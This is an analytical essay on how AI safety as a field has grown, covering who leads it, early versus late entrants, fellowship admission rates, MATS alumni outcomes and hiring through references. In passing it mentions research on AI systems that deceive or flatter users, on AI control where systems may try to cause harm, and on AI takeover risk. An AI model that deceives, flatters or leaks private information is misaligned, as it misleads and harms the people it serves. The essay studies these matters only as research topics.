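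Yudkowsky kept his influence after MIRI's programme ended. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued in a widely discussed book that superhuman AI would kill everyone. An early entrant can evidently keep public attention after most of the field has moved on to other methods.

### Late arrivals who lead

Yoshua Bengio's career shows how quickly prior standing can make up for entering a field late. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for his work on deep learning, and turned most of his attention to safety only in 2023. Within about two years he had chaired an international scientific report on AI safety and founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build safer AI. Few early entrants could have persuaded dozens of governments to take part in such a report.

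None of the four people who were trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in October 2026 had made a career in AI safety, though together the trustees elect most of the company's board. They were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Two of them had joined that year. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety one.

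Marius Hobbhahn had no such reputation. He was finishing a doctorate in machine learning when he co-founded Apollo Research in 2023 to test whether AI systems deceive the people who use them. He argued at the time that the field had a lot of talent that existing organisations were growing too slowly to absorb. He admitted he was biased, because he had just started an organisation. If he was right, a newcomer could become a leader by founding an organisation instead of waiting for a post at an existing one.

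People who start organisations and training programmes may have less status in AI safety than their titles suggest. *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that the field holds them in lower esteem than researchers, and that the training programmes "arrived late relative to need" and still have lower status than the research organisations they helped to build. Counting who runs which organisations would therefore miss any influence early entrants have gained over which ideas the field takes seriously.

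### Were the early entrants good or lucky?

Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, started a dispute about this less visible kind of standing. He sorts people in AI safety into four waves.

| Wave | When they entered | Ngo's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | Before about 2015, setting up the first institutions | Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Shane Legg |
| Old guard | Before about 2015, joining or supporting the founders | Christiano, Olah |
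| Safety scalers | About 2015 to 2020 | Hendrycks, Beth Barnes, Ngo himself |
| Newcomers | After about 2020 | Hobbhahn, Leo Gao |

Ngo believes that the best thinkers in the field are still disproportionately those who joined very early. He used to think they were lucky to be so right about AI progress when most academics were wrong, but he now thinks they were simply good. He argues that people who joined when the subject was obscure had to judge the arguments for themselves, while those who needed a softened message or the reassurance of seeing others join seldom think clearly about it. He has therefore lost interest in recruiting large numbers of people and would rather reach a few exceptional ones.

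His evidence is mostly personal. He finds his most insightful conversations tend to be with people from the earliest period, and warns that he based the four waves on gossip and intuition. He also chose the central people for each wave in hindsight, which leaves out anyone who joined in 2005, had poor ideas and drifted away.

One reply was that people had joined because their friends did. Its author estimated that about a dozen people who attended one college between 2017 and 2020 now work full-time in AI safety, far more than from other colleges at the same university. It seems unlikely that so many students in one place reached the same conclusion independently. The author conceded that friendship might have mattered less before 2017, so the reply casts more doubt on the ability of Ngo's third wave than on that of his first.

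Ngo himself suggested other explanations. The founders met and developed their ideas during the early years of blogging, and later entrants may have had no equivalent place to learn from one another. Effective altruism's growing role may have changed the kind of person the field attracted. Or the founders may seem brilliant because everyone else works within a set of ideas the founders invented and can't use those ideas as fluently as they can.

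This last possibility is a serious problem for Ngo's view. Transformer says AI safety has built a "parallel universe" for producing knowledge, outside the usual academic journals. If people in the field judge one another mainly by how well they use the founders' concepts, the founders will do well whether or not the concepts are right. Some critics in the same discussion thought much of Yudkowsky's outlook now appears overconfident and probably wrong.

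Another participant asked why the field had been left to students. The writer Vernor Vinge had set out many of its central ideas in a well-known essay in 1993, but no established researcher took them up. The participant had worried about AI takeover as a student in 1994, but assumed that plenty of cleverer people would deal with it and went into cryptography instead. To become an early entrant, someone therefore had to recognise the problem early, believe that nobody else was going to solve it, and perhaps not have much of a career to lose.

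### What counting can settle

The FLI and Open Philanthropy lists can show how many early entrants reached leading posts, but Ngo's claim is about who thinks best. Holding a post is weak evidence of that, particularly when other early entrants do the hiring. The lists also begin too late to test his claim. Of the 15 people he names in his first two waves, only Bostrom, Christiano and Anna Salamon won FLI grants. The 79 people at FLI's Puerto Rico conference might make a better list, although the organisers presumably invited people who were already prominent.

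A researcher could test the argument about friendship more directly by taking everyone who attended a few colleges in certain years and recording who entered AI safety, when, and whom they already knew in the field. If Ngo is right, people who joined without knowing anyone in the field should have done better afterwards than those who followed their friends. If the two groups did equally well, deciding for oneself would not be the sign of ability he thinks it is.

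If the early years of blogging made the founders of AI safety exceptional, people who founded newer branches of the field after 2020 should be less impressive, even though they too were first. If they are equally impressive, founding something may matter more than when it was founded.

Job and citation counts can't show whether the founders seem brilliant only to people who share their ideas, because those people award most of the jobs and citations. To test this, judges with no stake in the field would have to rate work without knowing who wrote it, or someone would have to compare past predictions about AI by everyone on an early list of people in the field with those by everyone on a late list.

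## Whether the early advantage in AI safety is shrinking

The early entrants, meaning people who were working on AI safety by the end of 2018, are now a small minority of the field. But a minority can still do most of the hiring, so the field's growth alone does not show that their advantage has shrunk. It matters more whether newcomers can find jobs and funding without their help.

### How much the field has grown

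One public estimate put the AI safety field at the equivalent of about 400 full-time workers in 2022. The same author's September 2025 estimate was about 1,100, with roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy.

Taken at face value, these figures mean the field grew by 40 percent a year, doubling about every two years. The author's fitted curve for the technical figures gives only 21 percent a year, or a doubling every three and a half years. The estimates differ partly because the 2025 list includes organisations that the 2022 one missed. For the curve, the author also counted each organisation's present staff from the day it opened, so DeepMind appears with 30 safety researchers in 2010. At either rate, the field grew far faster than the scientific literature, for which Price gave a doubling time of ten years.

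The count probably misses many people. It covers organisations known for AI safety, so it leaves out researchers in universities and companies who study the same problems under another name, and it includes few Chinese groups. It lists 10 technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, but a researcher there put the number at about 18. The count also overcounts in places. It includes 25 people at one Cambridge centre, though someone who works there thought only about a quarter of the centre's work was relevant.

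No comparable count for 2026 seems to exist. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, but the guess covered only staff at AI companies. Conference papers suggest that growth has continued. The three main machine learning conferences accepted 48 papers on AI safety in 2022 and 744 in 2025, according to a tally that used an AI model to classify them. Two of the three had already accepted 999 in 2026. Papers increased fifteenfold between 2022 and 2025, while the headcount less than tripled. Many of the authors presumably work outside the organisations on the list.

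The list also gives a rough idea of how much growth has reduced the older institutions' share of the field. Organisations that date from 2016 or earlier have about 88 of the 620 active technical FTEs, or 14 percent, while those that date from 2022 or later have about three fifths.

But a new organisation may have founders who entered the field early. Early entrants founded or co-founded Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center, Transluce and the Center for AI Safety, all of which opened in 2021 or later. Transformer describes METR, which tests what AI models can do, as originally a project of the Alignment Research Center. Adding these five organisations raises the share from 14 to about 30 percent. Even that figure is weak evidence about individuals, because many of the staff at an old organisation may have joined last year.

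### Many trainees and few junior jobs

Most newcomers to technical research now try to enter through a fellowship, a programme of a few months in which they work on a project under a mentor. These programmes expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice as many people as the whole field had in 2025 by the count above. That total will count some people more than once, because some fellows complete more than one fellowship. Clay, in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, found that 11 percent of 647 alumni of nine fellowships had done another one afterwards.

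Many fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. MATS, one of the largest, accepted 33 percent in summer 2022 and 4.3 percent in summer 2025. For summer 2026, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) reports that 126 of 2,203 applicants, or 5.7 percent, received offers.

These rates make entry look harder than it is for someone who keeps trying. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026), about 26 percent of the summer applicants had applied before. If admissions decisions were independent, a person with a 5.7 percent chance at each of five programmes would have about a 25 percent chance of getting into at least one. They probably aren't independent, since the same strong applicants will win several places. Competition was already fierce in 2018, when Open Philanthropy accepted under 4 percent of applicants for its first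 AI fellowships.

The bigger obstacle may be finding a job after the fellowship. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) examined 69 openings at eight AI safety organisations on one day in June. Only 6 percent, about four jobs, were open to people early in their careers, while 46 percent had senior titles such as director or head of a department. Only 11 advertisements stated a minimum amount of experience, and the median was four years. The sample is small and limited to organisations whose vacancies a program could read, and much hiring happens without an advertisement.

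In 1979, early computer science had the opposite problem, with almost seven academic posts open for each new PhD who wanted one. AI safety has empty posts too, but mostly for experienced people. Organisations struggle to find research managers and heads of operations. Only 30 to 60 people worldwide assess grants for AI safety, and some say they lack the time to look into promising projects.

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about what was holding them back. A major problem was the shortage of senior researchers who could supervise others. Organisations with money to hire still could not take on people who needed training, so they looked for candidates who could work alone from the start.

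Rapid growth alone makes experienced people scarce. If nobody leaves a field that grows by 40 percent a year, only 19 percent of its members have been in it for at least five years. The share is 39 percent at 21 percent growth and 78 percent at 5 percent growth. People who entered AI safety several years ago therefore now benefit more from open posts than newcomers do. This advantage should continue while the field grows quickly and fade a few years after growth slows.

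Experience in other fields could fill the gap sooner, but it does not transfer easily, and Bengio's rapid rise in AI safety was evidently unusual. In interviews with 18 professionals trying to move into AI safety, most with long careers in other fields, one described an eight-stage application that took eight months, for a job managing a small team. Some employers asked whether applicants attended community events and knew the field's vocabulary.

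Grant-making is a partial exception. Funders hiring grant-makers must often choose between an experienced outsider and a young person who shares their aims, and some choose the young person. At least one grant-maker took the job straight from graduate school. A few newcomers can therefore influence where funding goes well before they could expect to lead a research group.

### Why a reference counts for so much

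Employers told MATS that the best evidence about a candidate came from working with them directly, or hearing from a trusted colleague who had. They valued this more than credentials, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references were of little use because, as one complaint went, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

Employers have some reason to distrust applications and coding tests. MATS (2026) found that information from applications explained at most about a quarter of the variation in how mentors later rated fellows. Scores on a coding test predicted who got in, but not how well they did in the programme.

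Relying on trusted references favours people with connections to early entrants, even if nobody intends this. Employers trust a reference only when they know who wrote it. The researchers whom most employers know have usually been in the field for a long time, or trained under someone who has. Each can supervise only a few people, who then have a valuable reference for their next application. An equally able person with an unknown supervisor has to rely on evidence that employers trust less.

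MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* (2026) allows a rough test. Mentors ranked the applicants they wanted, and those near the top got offers. Mentors ranked 19.6 percent of applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7.2 percent of the others. Some of the others had no references on record, often because they had dropped out early. Excluding them raises the second figure to about 9 percent, so applicants with such a referee were roughly twice as likely to be ranked.

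Part of that difference must come from experience, since someone with a referee in the field has probably already worked in it. Connections were also not essential, since about three quarters of the people whom mentors ranked had no referee at an AI safety organisation.

Fellows with a referee in AI safety did only slightly better once they were in the programme. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* (2026) compared 86 fellows from an earlier cohort. Mentors gave the 32 with such a referee an average of 7.65 out of 10, and the other 54 an average of 7.31. Adding referee type to the reviewers' scores did not improve predictions of mentors' ratings. The references were not necessarily misleading, since people admitted without a well-placed referee may have been stronger in other ways, which would narrow the gap among those admitted.

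MATS has proposed that every fellow leave with a structured evaluation from their mentor. This could help fellows whose mentors have few contacts, but not the much larger number of applicants fellowships reject.

### What happened to MATS alumni

MATS (2026) surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025. The table covers cohorts 4 (summer 2023) through 8 (summer 2025) and combines the subgroups within each cohort.

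| Cohort | Respondents | Published after MATS | Received funding after MATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 70% | 90% |
| 5 | 10 | 100% | 90% |
| 6 | 23 | 74% | 65% |
| 7 | 30 | 73% | 30% |
| 8 | 33 | 36% | 21% |

The share who received funding fell from 90 percent to 21 percent. Cohort 8 had barely finished when the survey went out, so its figures mean little. The drop from cohort 6 to cohort 7 is more interesting, because about the same share of each had published but less than half as many of cohort 7 had received funding. If less time were the only difference, cohort 7's publication rate should probably have been lower too.

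The drop does not prove that money has become harder to get. Most respondents said they worked at an AI safety organisation, and people with salaried jobs have less need for grants. The survey was voluntary, and alumni with successful careers were probably more willing to answer it. MATS also counted anyone who left the funding question blank as having received no funding.

The survey's job figures are hard to trust. They show at least 83 percent of respondents in every subgroup working at AI safety organisations, but MATS's written summary gives a range of 50 to 80 percent or more. They also show at least half of each subgroup working at leading AI companies, whereas Clay found that most fellowship alumni still in the field worked for non-profits.

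In the survey, MATS alumni most often credited increased research or technical skill (32 people), followed by a stronger CV (30) and professional connections (24), while 21 named a reference from their mentor. The same summary is therefore wrong to say that alumni credited connections and a stronger CV more often than better skills. The survey does not show that MATS mainly helps people by introducing them to insiders.

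Clay estimated that about 80 percent of alumni across the nine fellowships were still working in AI safety. He made this estimate quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement of what counted. His data came from LinkedIn, where people who left the field may be less likely to mention a fellowship. If the figure is roughly right, most people who get a fellowship stay in the field, and the difficult step is getting one.

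### Where newcomers are gaining ground

Newcomers depend less on early entrants when they can work for employers outside the field's original network. The largest technical employer in the 2025 count was the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, with 50 FTEs. The largest policy organisation was the European AI Office, which opened in 2024 and also had 50. Government posts may require citizenship, security clearance or a law degree, and joining AI safety early provides none of these. Early entrants can still take the top jobs, as Christiano did at the American institute.

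Universities have also become more important. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the main machine learning conferences (56 percent) had a link to a known AI safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available texts did (16 percent). The 2019 figure is very uncertain because there were so few papers, and the count will have missed some links. But most of the recent growth in published work seems to come from people the older organisations neither employ nor fund.

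New specialties also give newcomers a chance to establish themselves. Two examples are evaluations, which test whether AI systems have dangerous abilities or deceive their users, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. METR and Apollo Research, which work on evaluations, and Goodfire, an interpretability company, all started in 2023 or 2024. Together they had 79 technical FTEs in 2025, nearly as many as all the surviving organisations founded in 2016 or earlier combined.

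Interpretability has had 657 conference papers since 2019, so it is no longer an empty field. Control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm, has had only nine. A newcomer might still be among the first in a specialty like control, though some new subjects have few conference papers because their researchers publish elsewhere.

Recent entrants also start their own organisations. According to MATS (2026), 10 percent of its alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups that are still active. At least four of the 37 winners of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants, or 11 percent, later founded an organisation or university centre. The MATS alumni have had much less time, so starting an organisation does not appear to have become harder. The comparison is loose, because a start-up with two employees counts as much as a large research centre, and MATS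 selects its fellows carefully. It also does not show that the newer organisations will become as influential as the older ones.

### Is the field too closed?

Critics of AI safety's insularity argue that a small group still decides which ideas matter. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, describes researchers, employers and donors who often share offices and social circles. Coefficient Giving alone had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. People can join the AI Alignment Forum, a website where many researchers publish, once existing members trust them, and a job in the field is not enough.

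A closed group may also overlook what outsiders already know. Researchers who study language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability tend to reinvent methods because they don't engage with mainstream academic work. Hendrycks, the head of the Center for AI Safety, has attributed interpretability's popularity to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". If he is right, early entrants can influence which new specialties grow, even when newcomers do most of the work.

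People in the field say that working closely together saves time. Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says that even a fast conference takes about three months to publish a paper, which he compares to three years in slower fields. Peer review in computer science also works poorly, and some overworked reviewers have ChatGPT do their reviews. Forums offer quick, detailed discussion that anyone can read. Alex Altair, who recently recruited for a small research group, says it is much easier to take on someone he already knows than to vet a stranger.

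The argument from speed is stronger for publishing than for hiring. A preprint or forum post reaches readers sooner than a journal article, but an eight-month recruitment process is not quick. Altair's point explains why employers prefer people they know, but they save time by passing over equally good strangers. Conference papers from outside the network can reduce early entrants' influence over ideas while doing little to change this hiring preference.

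### AI agents and the value of experience

AI agents, which can carry out long tasks on their own, could make experience either more or less valuable. The people MATS interviewed mostly expected it to become more valuable. They said senior engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while junior ones often accept it and have to rewrite it later. Employers expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, and they expected to need more research taste. Most technical organisations expected people who can create new research agendas to become more valuable within two years.

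These were forecasts, and MATS had not formally checked how its similar predictions from 2024 turned out. They were also about seniority rather than early entry. A software engineer with ten years in industry may be better at judging an agent's code than someone who has spent those years writing about AI risk.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested AI agents on ten problems, including deception, flattery of users and leaking private information. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way to train a small model out of the bad behaviour, and ran the training for about half an hour. A separate program scored the result, and the agents built on one another's best attempts for up to 48 hours.

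For comparison, 28 people each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years. They submitted ideas for seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, while the humans closed 20 percent.

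The contest favoured the agents. They could try a method, see its score and improve it, while the people had to submit an idea without testing it. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck will have inflated it somewhat. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the result as a direct comparison between the agents and the people.

Another part of the study is a better test of whether experienced people choose better directions. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The human ideas did not improve the results. This is some evidence against the view that agents will make human taste more valuable, at least on problems where a test can measure success. However, all the agents had read published human research, and people had chosen the problems and the tests. Most of the 28 researchers had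 also entered the field recently, so the study provides little evidence about the value of ten years' experience.

Agents seem to do worse when success is harder to measure. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked AI models which of two proposals for safety research experienced researchers would prefer. The best model agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77 percent for another experienced person. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the model may have done little better than guessing, which would give 50 percent.

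A reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the model had a fair chance to think. By the reader's calculation, the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the model had no web access. Agreement is also an imperfect measure. Researchers who learned the subject from the same few people may agree because they share its founders' assumptions, and a model that disagreed with them could be right. Testing whether experience improves judgement would require carrying out the proposals and seeing which produced useful results.

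For now, agents may make it easier for newcomers to run experiments but harder for them to develop research taste. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, so running five agents for 48 hours would cost around $960, plus the cost of the processors that train the models. A MATS fellow has a computing budget of $8,000 a month and could afford experiments that once needed a team. But junior researchers have usually developed taste by running experiments under supervision. If employers give that work to agents, fewer newcomers will get the chance to learn, and the people who learned before agents arrived could become even harder to replace.
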